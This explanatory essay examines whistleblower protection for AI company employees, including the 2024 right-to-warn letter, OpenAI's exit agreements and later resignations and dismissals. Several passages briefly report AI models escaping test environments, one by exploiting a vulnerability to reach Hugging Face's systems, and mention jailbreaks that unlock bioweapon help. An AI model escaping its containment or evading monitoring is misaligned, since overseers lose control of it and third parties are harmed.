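# Protecting AI Employees Who Warn the Public: Right-to-Warn Proposals, Press Disclosure and Trade Secrets

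## Whistleblower protection and the 2024 call for a right to warn

A whistleblower is someone who discloses wrongdoing or danger inside their own organisation to people who might act on it. Whistleblower protection is the law that forbids employers from retaliating, whether by dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or taking away shares. Most of this law concerns reports to managers and government officials. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for broader protection. It asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about the technology's risks without retaliation, including in public as a last resort. The letter gave the proposal its name, the right to warn.

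### At-will employment and its exceptions

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, and they can quit on the same terms. By default, a dismissed employee has no legal claim. A whistleblower fired for speaking out therefore needs to find a specific rule that prohibits dismissal for that reason.

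*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the legal research group LawAI, maps the patchwork of US whistleblower protections in some detail. No federal statute covers private employees in general. Congress has instead passed narrower laws, often for a single industry. One protects railroad workers who report safety violations, another protects employees of food companies, and a third protects anyone who files a complaint with the federal workplace-safety agency. State statutes fill some of the gaps. California Labor Code § 1102.5 matters most for AI because most companies building the most advanced models have their headquarters in California. It protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, either inside the company or to a government agency.

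Judges in most states have added a further exception. An employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, for example because the employee refused to commit a crime. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress from the National Whistleblower Center and its co-signers, counts 47 such states. LawAI points out that the result depends so heavily on how a particular court reads the facts that whistleblowers often cannot predict it, even with a lawyer's help. They may therefore have to risk their careers without knowing whether they are protected.

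Statutes can leave the same doubt. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, on an employee who wonders whether a safety worry is financial enough to interest the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. She said such a person does not want to "go out on a limb and take a guess".

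### The steps of a retaliation claim

Details vary by statute, but a claim usually has the same five steps. The employee must establish the first four and the employer the fifth.

1. The employee made a protected disclosure, meaning one about a subject the statute covers, to a recipient the statute accepts. The employee need not have been right. Under the common "reasonable belief" standard, someone who was mistaken keeps the protection if the belief was reasonable on what they knew.
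2. The employer knew of the disclosure, or at least suspected it. A manager who had never heard of a report cannot have punished anyone for it.
3. The employer did something harmful. Dismissal is the plain case, but demotion and blacklisting count under many statutes too.
4. The disclosure helped to cause the harm.
5. The employer may still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

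The better whistleblowers hide their identity, the harder it is for them to show that the employer knew they had made the report and was reacting to it.

Whistleblower retaliation cases are mostly disputes over why the employee was dismissed, and the legal test for cause can decide the outcome. Suppose an engineer misses two deadlines, reports a danger, and is dismissed three weeks later. Under a "but-for" test, the engineer must show that the dismissal would not have happened without the report, and the missed deadlines may well defeat the claim. Under a "contributing factor" test, the engineer must show only that the report more likely than not played some part in the decision. Helpful evidence can include suspicious timing, a sudden change in performance reviews, or a departure from the company's normal procedure. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a markedly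 higher standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer over the deadlines alone.

Congress wrote this test into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a corporate-fraud law passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, and California applies it to claims under § 1102.5. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove retaliatory intent. An employee who wins can typically get money, their old job back, or both.

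Even with a favourable test, outsiders can rarely tell what happened. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and attributed it to sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If the account is right, it would be easy to establish that the company knew of her concerns and that she was harmed, and the dispute would be about the company's reasons. But a lawyer would first ask whether she had made a protected disclosure, since an objection to a risky launch does not obviously report a violation of the law.

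### Whom the employee tells, and about what

Internal disclosure goes to someone within the company, such as a manager, the compliance office or the board. Government disclosure goes to a regulator, law enforcement or a legislature. Public disclosure goes to the press or directly to the public. Lawmakers have reasons to treat these audiences differently. A manager can fix a problem without information leaving the company, and an official can investigate while keeping the information confidential. Public disclosure gives up that confidentiality and can reach competitors and people who might misuse the information. But a journalist does not answer to the company and may act when a manager or an official has chosen not to. According to LawAI, the reports that § 1102.5 protects are those made internally or to the government.

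The other variable is whether a disclosure concerns a breach of law or a danger that breaks no law. With a new technology, dangers of the second kind may be the more serious, because legislators have not yet written the rules. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets round its safeguards), the model can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If an employee who worked on the tests tells the government, § 1102.5 does not protect that employee unless the release violated some law or regulation.

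Sayidali and colleagues discuss an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and went to a government body beforehand.

Most of this patchwork of whistleblower law protects only reports of lawbreaking. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* finds this limit in both statutes and judge-made doctrine. One exception is the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only government employees. It has for decades protected disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, so a warning about a serious and identifiable danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a law. Illinois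 uses nearly the same words to protect all employees in the state. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state exception, which seems too strict given the Illinois statute. California has since added a separate protection for warnings about catastrophic AI risks, with a much higher threshold.

Where no such rule applies, an employee can try to report the danger as a violation of some other law. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who disclosed what the company knew about its products' effects on children, did this when she told the SEC that Facebook had misled investors. Bloomberg Tax cites her case as a sign that existing laws fit such disclosures poorly. This approach works only if the company misled investors, which may not be the case when an employee is worried about biological weapons.

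US statutes give the least protection to employees who warn the public about a danger that breaks no law, because they favour public disclosure least and cover lawful dangers least. The signatories of the 2024 call cared most about this kind of warning.

### The letter of 4 June 2024

The group formed around Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and refused to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a term that forbids criticism of the company even when it is based on public facts. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company staff, his account on the web forum LessWrong of that refusal started the conversations that led to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

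Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven named signatories, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was then working at either company. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, they said, and none to share it with civil society. An executive order of October 2023 required disclosure of safety-testing plans to the US Commerce Department, but TIME noted that the public had no right to see them. The signatories also thought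 that financial incentives would keep the companies from volunteering the rest. They concluded that until there was effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements, which forbid staff to reveal non-public information, allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves, which might be the ones neglecting the problem. The usual whistleblower laws did not help, because they centre on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

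The signatories then asked the companies to commit to four principles.

Under Principle 1, the company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids disparaging it over risk-related concerns. It also would not retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit", which in practice means shares that an employee has already earned. The retaliation clause does not cover dismissal, so the principle protects former employees more than those who want to stay.

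Under Principle 2, the company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that staff could check the anonymity for themselves. The independent organisation falls outside the usual audiences for whistleblowing, which are the employer, the state and the press, and the signatories did not name a candidate.

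Principle 3 would commit the company to supporting "a culture of open criticism" and allowing staff to raise risk-related concerns with the public, the board, regulators or the independent organisation, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". It sets no order for these disclosures, so an employee could go to a newspaper first, as long as they revealed no trade secret. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The principle would cover a researcher who says publicly that the company is rushing its safety tests and explains in general terms why that is dangerous.

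Principle 4 goes further by committing the company not to retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". Confidential information is a broader category than trade secrets, since an internal memo can be confidential without being valuable to a competitor. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

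Under this rule, going to the press becomes a last resort only once the company has built an adequate channel for raising concerns, meaning one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If a company offered only an internal hotline, its staff could still go straight to the press. This gives companies a reason to build the channel, because staff would then have to raise concerns through it first.

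Principle 4 would be hard to apply as a rule because it leaves a lot open. The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate, or when it has failed. A process has perhaps not failed if the board listens carefully and disagrees, but perhaps it has if the board stays silent for a month. The signatories also made no provision for a danger that would arrive before the process could finish. The treatment of trade secrets is unclear because the proviso in principle 3 does not reappear in principle 4. An employee could therefore read "confidential information" as including trade secrets, while a company would surely read the two principles together. The final sentence covers reporting "concerns", which is not quite a freedom to publish documents. The signatories made no separate rule for details that would help someone cause harm, such as a working method of attack, though they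 accepted that confidential information should not be released unnecessarily.

### Promises and statutes

All four principles are commitments for companies to make, and the signatories did not ask for a statute. A voluntary commitment can take effect quickly because a company can waive its own confidentiality agreements, for disclosures to anyone it chooses, without waiting for legislation. But the commitment binds only the company that makes it, and a later management may withdraw it. An employee dismissed in breach of it would probably have to persuade a court that the promise had become part of a contract. Asking for voluntary commitments is also in tension with the signatories' earlier statement that they did not trust "bespoke structures of corporate governance" to overcome the companies' financial incentives.

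OpenAI said at the time that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and that it was proud of its safety record. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. In November 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told Bloomberg Tax that the company had voided its non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, which met the main demand of principle 1. She added that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues, "including to any national, federal, state, or local government agency". She did not mention the press, and the company still forbade disclosing trade secrets.

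By then the appeal had moved to Congress, and Bloomberg Tax reported that AI workers wanted specific protection in federal law. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the OpenAI group, called it naive to think the companies could police themselves. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, argued for legislation on the grounds that courts would be reluctant to create protections for AI workers where lawmakers had not.

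In December 2025 two of the 2024 signatories, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, joined Lessig, Russell and ten organisations in writing to the leaders of both houses of Congress. Their immediate aim was to stop preemption, a federal override of state AI laws. According to MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*, supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. The co-signers argued that a right to report violations means little if Congress has removed the laws that a company might violate. They also asked Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which, in LawAI's reading, would cover dangers even where no one has broken a law.

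They did not ask for protection of disclosures to the press. This is a little surprising, because their "prime example" of what insiders can achieve was a press disclosure. Documents that reached the media showed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors.

Public appeals by AI staff have since grown far larger. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if needed. Such an appeal can be made without confidential information, so it belongs with the open criticism of principle 3. The harder case in principle 4 has had fewer advocates in Washington. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to improve the pending bills by banning companies from imposing silencing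 agreements in the first place, protecting unpaid outside testers, and expressly prohibiting the clawback of equity. They opened with Kokotajlo's decision to warn the public, but the employee in their hypothetical case goes to a government body.

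## What happened when AI company staff went public

Most AI company employees known for warning the public had already resigned when they did so. The people OpenAI dismissed in disputed circumstances had mostly raised concerns inside the company or shared material with outside experts, and they told their stories publicly only after losing their jobs. The closest case to a dismissal for talking to the press was at Google, which fired the engineer Blake Lemoine in July 2022 after he told the Washington Post that one of its chatbots was sentient, though Google cited breaches of its data-security policies. Protection for current staff who talk to the press, the most contested part of the right to warn, has therefore rarely been tested.

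### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. He said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Like other departing employees, he received a separation agreement to sign. It barred signatories from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested shares (strictly, rights to part of the profits). According to OpenAI's paperwork, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep the shares.

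OpenAI could also pressure former employees by excluding them from share sales, which the documents allowed. Its shares did not trade on any exchange, so employees could sell them only in occasional sales that the company arranged. Former employees might keep their shares but never be able to sell them.

Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. He refused to sign and assumed he had lost the money. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

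He described his choice on LessWrong, apparently without going to a regulator first. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported the terms of the agreement. In the same week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products.

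Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. She also reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign. Altman's signatures made his explanation harder to accept, though they do not prove that he had read the clause.

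On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, would therefore keep his. OpenAI also released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, unless the company had promised not to disparage them in return, and dropped the clause from its standard paperwork.

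OpenAI reversed course less than a week after the first article, with no court or regulator involved. Of the cases here, this one has the most direct link between a public disclosure and a change in what a company did. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The disclosure concerned a contract, which a journalist could read and quote without technical knowledge or any risk of publishing something dangerous. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping the clause, which it said it had never used, whereas delaying a product or slowing down research would have been a far greater sacrifice.

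### The SEC complaint and the Facebook precedent

On 1 July 2024, a group of anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about the agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports to the agency, and the group asked it to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

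The Washington Post reported the complaint within two weeks, on 13 July, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to Reuters. OpenAI pointed to its whistleblower policy and its removal of the non-disparagement terms. The SEC rarely says whether it is investigating a company, so outsiders cannot easily tell what became of the complaint. It did reach lawmakers, and Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year. Because the complainants stayed anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them suffered for complaining.

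Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, also took her 2021 disclosures to both the SEC and the press, but she was a media-first whistleblower, meaning she told a journalist before any authority. She was in contact with Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal for months before her lawyers filed anything with the SEC. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents and left the company in May 2021. The Journal began publishing its articles in September, and by then she was also working with lawyers on at least eight complaints to the SEC. She revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

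Facebook said Haugen and the Wall Street Journal had misrepresented its research, and Mark Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit above safety. But within two weeks of the first article, Facebook paused plans for a version of Instagram for children. Dozens of US states later sued its parent company, Meta, over harm to young users. Haugen had already left, so Facebook could not dismiss her, and it appears not to have sued her.

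Haugen backed her disclosures with documents, which most people warning about AI have not done, so Facebook could dispute what its research on teenage girls meant but not that it existed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) observed that the people behind the 2024 right-to-warn letter called their company reckless but gave few details. This was partly because of confidentiality agreements, as the signatories said. A forecast that future systems will escape control is also harder to support with documents than a claim about existing users whom the company has already studied.

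### Public resignations in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

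Coxon's warning did not rest on secret information. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon had not called either company's safety work fake, but thought it inadequate given the pressure on the companies. In his view, their researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would have to cut corners.

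Coxon also gave up money. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. He lost shares he had not yet earned, under ordinary terms that apply to anyone who leaves early, whereas Kokotajlo had risked losing shares he had already earned. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. His posts were harder to dismiss as marketing because he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

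Neither company commented immediately, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did. He wrote publicly that Coxon was right, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was still working there when he wrote this, so at least at Anthropic, a senior employee could make a serious public criticism without first resigning.

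In the following weeks, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that development needed to slow down, as Izaguirre (2026) recounts in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay for breaking the law. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former staff to come forward openly or in confidence, according to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

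It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems, so politicians already had plenty of reason to act. The executives' agreement was only a statement. Izaguirre notes that a coordinated slowdown faced several obstacles, and that the steps the companies agreed on with the White House in late September were voluntary.

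David Robinson's departure from OpenAI drew less attention, but he had a closer view of its safety procedures. He had led the writing of the safety reports for twelve of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October.

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, its basic method of looking for problems by trial and error and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He wanted layers of safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. A week later he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI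 safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson resigned days after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, but Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the two.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July 2026 staff appeal on slowing AI development, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. So AI companies seem fairly tolerant of staff who express alarm in general terms. The disputes that ended in dismissal were about specific decisions and access to information.

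### Dismissals with disputed reasons

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Sutskever and Leike's team, in April 2024, the month Kokotajlo left. The news site The Information reported that the company suspected him of leaking. Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later dismissed him for sending some ideas about preparing for AGI to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing drafts this way was normal. He also said the company had told him that the security memo was the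 reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again.

OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his departure and disputed his description of its security. If his account is accurate, he would have had good evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal, but he would still have needed a law that protects employees who tell a board about weak security.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had also raised her concerns internally. The company said she had discriminated on the basis of sex, which she denies. She had opposed its planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow sexual conversations with adult users, and worried that its protections for children might not be good enough. The press reported the case in February. Apart from the timing, there is little public evidence that she was dismissed for raising these concerns, and the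 timing alone cannot rule out the company's explanation.

OpenAI dismissed three researchers around the end of September 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead a programme for setting out the evidence that the company's systems are safe.

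METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter citing reports that the company might have limited the independent audit. Three days later Altman publicly promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the three researchers had gone.

OpenAI said that the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. They replied on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies that they also published.

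Korbak said that OpenAI had told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. The letter says that the investigation was unprecedented, that the company was still developing its policies during the work, and that he tried to follow the policies as they existed at the time.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, which mainly means that researchers can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and so notice when it plans something harmful. According to the letter, he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Aschenbrenner had said much the same about his own document two years earlier.

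Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the researchers, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

There was also a suspected leak to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about OpenAI's Astra model and the difficulty of monitoring it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they were not the source and did not know who was. They added that they had no motive to leak, because the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

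OpenAI has not said publicly what each of them did. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

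In their letter, the researchers confirm that Wang opened a message she should not have seen, and that Korbak and Balesni were working where the rules were unclear. A company that holds valuable and sometimes dangerous information needs to be able to enforce its rules for handling it. But dismissal is a severe response to an error reported within minutes, or to a breach of policies that are still being developed. OpenAI may well have evidence of something worse, but if it doesn't, the punishment looks out of proportion to the conduct the researchers describe.

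METR is an outside evaluator that OpenAI had invited in, not the employer, a government body or a newspaper, which makes the case awkward for whistleblower law. A statute that protects only reports to managers and officials might not cover a conversation with METR unless a court treated the evaluator as part of the company's own process. The 2024 letter had asked for a route to roughly this kind of independent organisation. Korbak and colleagues ended with a more modest request, that OpenAI state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving such groups less access, and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

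### Silent employees and unseen warnings

We cannot learn from these cases how many employees saw something alarming and kept quiet. Such employees can be hard to count. People who signed OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, promised not to mention the agreement, so outsiders could not distinguish their silence from contentment. One response was *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a public list of former staff and others who might be bound by such terms. Its compilers removed names as people reported that they were free to speak. Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, reported that OpenAI had recently released her, which means that an expert at an organisation that evaluates AI companies had been barred from disparaging one of them. Anyone who did not respond to the list might still have been bound, or might have chosen not to answer.

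The people who speak out are probably not typical. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth, Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, and Haugen has said that an investment in cryptocurrency gave her some financial security. An employee whose work visa depends on the job, or who cannot afford a year without pay, has much more to lose. In the 2024 letter, the signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous.

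Failed warnings also rarely become public. A journalist who cannot confirm a tip may publish nothing, and a manager who ignores a concern seldom announces it. Successful internal warnings are nearly as hard to see, because a company that quietly fixes a problem has no reason to publicize it. The public cases therefore overstate how often going to the press works, and probably how often internal channels fail, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for either route.

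The public may not learn why an employee was dismissed, even when the dismissal is widely reported. An employer may have sound legal or privacy reasons for not publishing the details of someone's misconduct, but staying silent would also protect an employer that was retaliating. Dismissed employees know what they did and what the company told them, but seldom know what managers said to each other. OpenAI's investigation file might settle much of the dispute over Korbak, Wang and Balesni, but the company has not released it.

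## Arguments for and against protecting disclosure to the public

Hardly anyone in this debate objects to protecting employees who report a danger to the government in confidence. LawAI notes that laws protecting them have proved less controversial than expected, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. People disagree about whether to protect employees who go to the press. Supporters of that protection have to show that public disclosure would prevent harm that a confidential report would not, and that preventing this harm is worth the exposed secrets, false alarms and mistrust that disclosure may bring.

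### Officials who cannot or will not act

If an employee tells a regulator that a company is doing something dangerous but legal, the regulator may have no power to stop it. Even an agency with the power may lack people who understand the danger, or may not want to confront an important company. The employee's report then changes nothing, and customers, investors and voters, who might have pressured the company, never hear of the danger.

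The law often lags behind new technology. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, newer services with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether an AI company would break the law even if it publicly misstated its test results and released a poorly safeguarded model that could carry out devastating cyberattacks. An agency that heard about this conduct might therefore have no rule to enforce.

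*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points to a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies and to distrust between Washington and Silicon Valley.

One reply is that the agencies could be improved. LawAI wants a designated government office experienced in handling sensitive AI information. An employee can also go to Congress, which can change the law and publish what it learns. In May 2025, two Meta researchers and four former colleagues gave Congress documents about risks to children from the company's products. The Washington Post covered the disclosure that September and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing, according to a letter from the two researchers' lawyers that Grassley (2026) attached to his letter to Meta. The public therefore learned of the problem through a disclosure to Congress, which whistleblower bills already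 protect. But this only works if a legislator takes an interest, and a committee may take months to act even when the danger is days away.

This argument is stronger the more often officials would fail to act. Bullock and Arnold described the US government's powers to gather information about AI as "almost nonexistent" in 2025. The argument is strong under those conditions and would weaken if Congress created a capable regulator.

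### How little companies have to disclose

The public would rely less on employees for information if companies had to publish what they know. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer from September 2026, sets out the US rules. No federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A new California law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their assessments of whether their technology could escape human control or help someone develop biological weapons.

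These rules leave a large gap. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach or effect on investors or consumers. Companies also restrict what their staff may choose to disclose. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London employees with legally binding limits on their speech.

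Congress could close the gap by requiring companies to report such behaviour, and Merken and Scarcella mention a bill that would do so. This has advantages over relying on whistleblowers, because it applies to every company, nobody has to risk a career, and officials can decide which details to keep secret. But a company may leave out or misdescribe what embarrasses it, and an employee may be the only person who can tell that it has. Bullock and Arnold point out that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers even though securities trading has detailed disclosure rules. Those whistleblowers reported to a regulator, though, so the figure shows the value of insiders but is little evidence for protecting disclosure to the press.

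Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that protecting public disclosure could be an alternative to heavier regulation. Companies would be free to innovate, and their staff could alert the public if a danger appeared. This seems optimistic, because it would depend on an employee noticing the danger in time and being brave enough to speak, and the company would have no duty to respond.

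### Whether publicity changes what companies do

OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements shows that press coverage can get an AI company to change a policy within days. AIWI examined six cases of named AI whistleblowers. All six had tried internal channels before taking their concerns outside, and some change at the company followed each case. Google, for example, pushed out Timnit Gebru after a dispute over her research on AI ethics, and AIWI says her case contributed to the creation of the company's responsible AI unit.

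The fact that all six cases led to some change is limited evidence that publicity works, because people tend to remember whistleblowers who had an effect, and "some change" is a low bar. In one case, the product stayed on the market and the company updated certain safety features. We also don't know what the companies would have done without the publicity.

A 1998 study by Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus compared internal and external whistleblowers among 33 people whose employers had wrongfully fired them for reporting wrongdoing. Those who had gone outside the organisation tended to bring about more change but suffered more extensive retaliation. They also had better evidence of wrongdoing, which might explain much of their success. Because everyone in the sample had lost their job, the study leaves out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem.

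Publicity can also bring out other witnesses. Wilson and colleagues describe how ten more Boeing employees came forward after the death of the whistleblower Joshua Dean. Earlier whistleblowers had each seen part of the problem without knowing about the others, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them one at a time. A government office could also connect such reports if enough people sent them there.

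Some managers say that leaks make a company less likely to change. Grassley's letter quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who told a staff meeting that people think a leak will put pressure on the company to change things, but "The opposite is more likely." The Verge reported the remark in February 2025. He might be right in some cases, because managers may fear that giving way to one leak will encourage the next, and a public accusation can make people defend a decision they would otherwise have reconsidered. But he was complaining to employees about the number of leaks, so he had an obvious reason to tell them that leaking was futile.

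Meta does seem to have become stricter about leaks. The researchers' lawyers allege that it marked documents with codes unique to each employee, tried to identify the two anonymous researchers and then dismissed both in 2026. The lawyers say Meta attributed at least one dismissal to a reorganisation. If the allegations are true, they show that the company became harsher towards whistleblowers, but not that it refused to make its products safer. Disclosures also reach people outside management. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and awarded the state $375 million. One of the six who had gone to Congress testified in that case, though we can't tell how much the disclosures contributed to the verdict.

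### Trust and candour inside the company

Protecting disclosure to the public might make internal channels work better, even if no employee ever goes public. Managers have a stronger reason to investigate an engineer's report of a serious danger if they know the engineer may lawfully go to a newspaper when the company ignores the warning. This works only if employees are willing to report to the company first and managers fear publicity enough to act.

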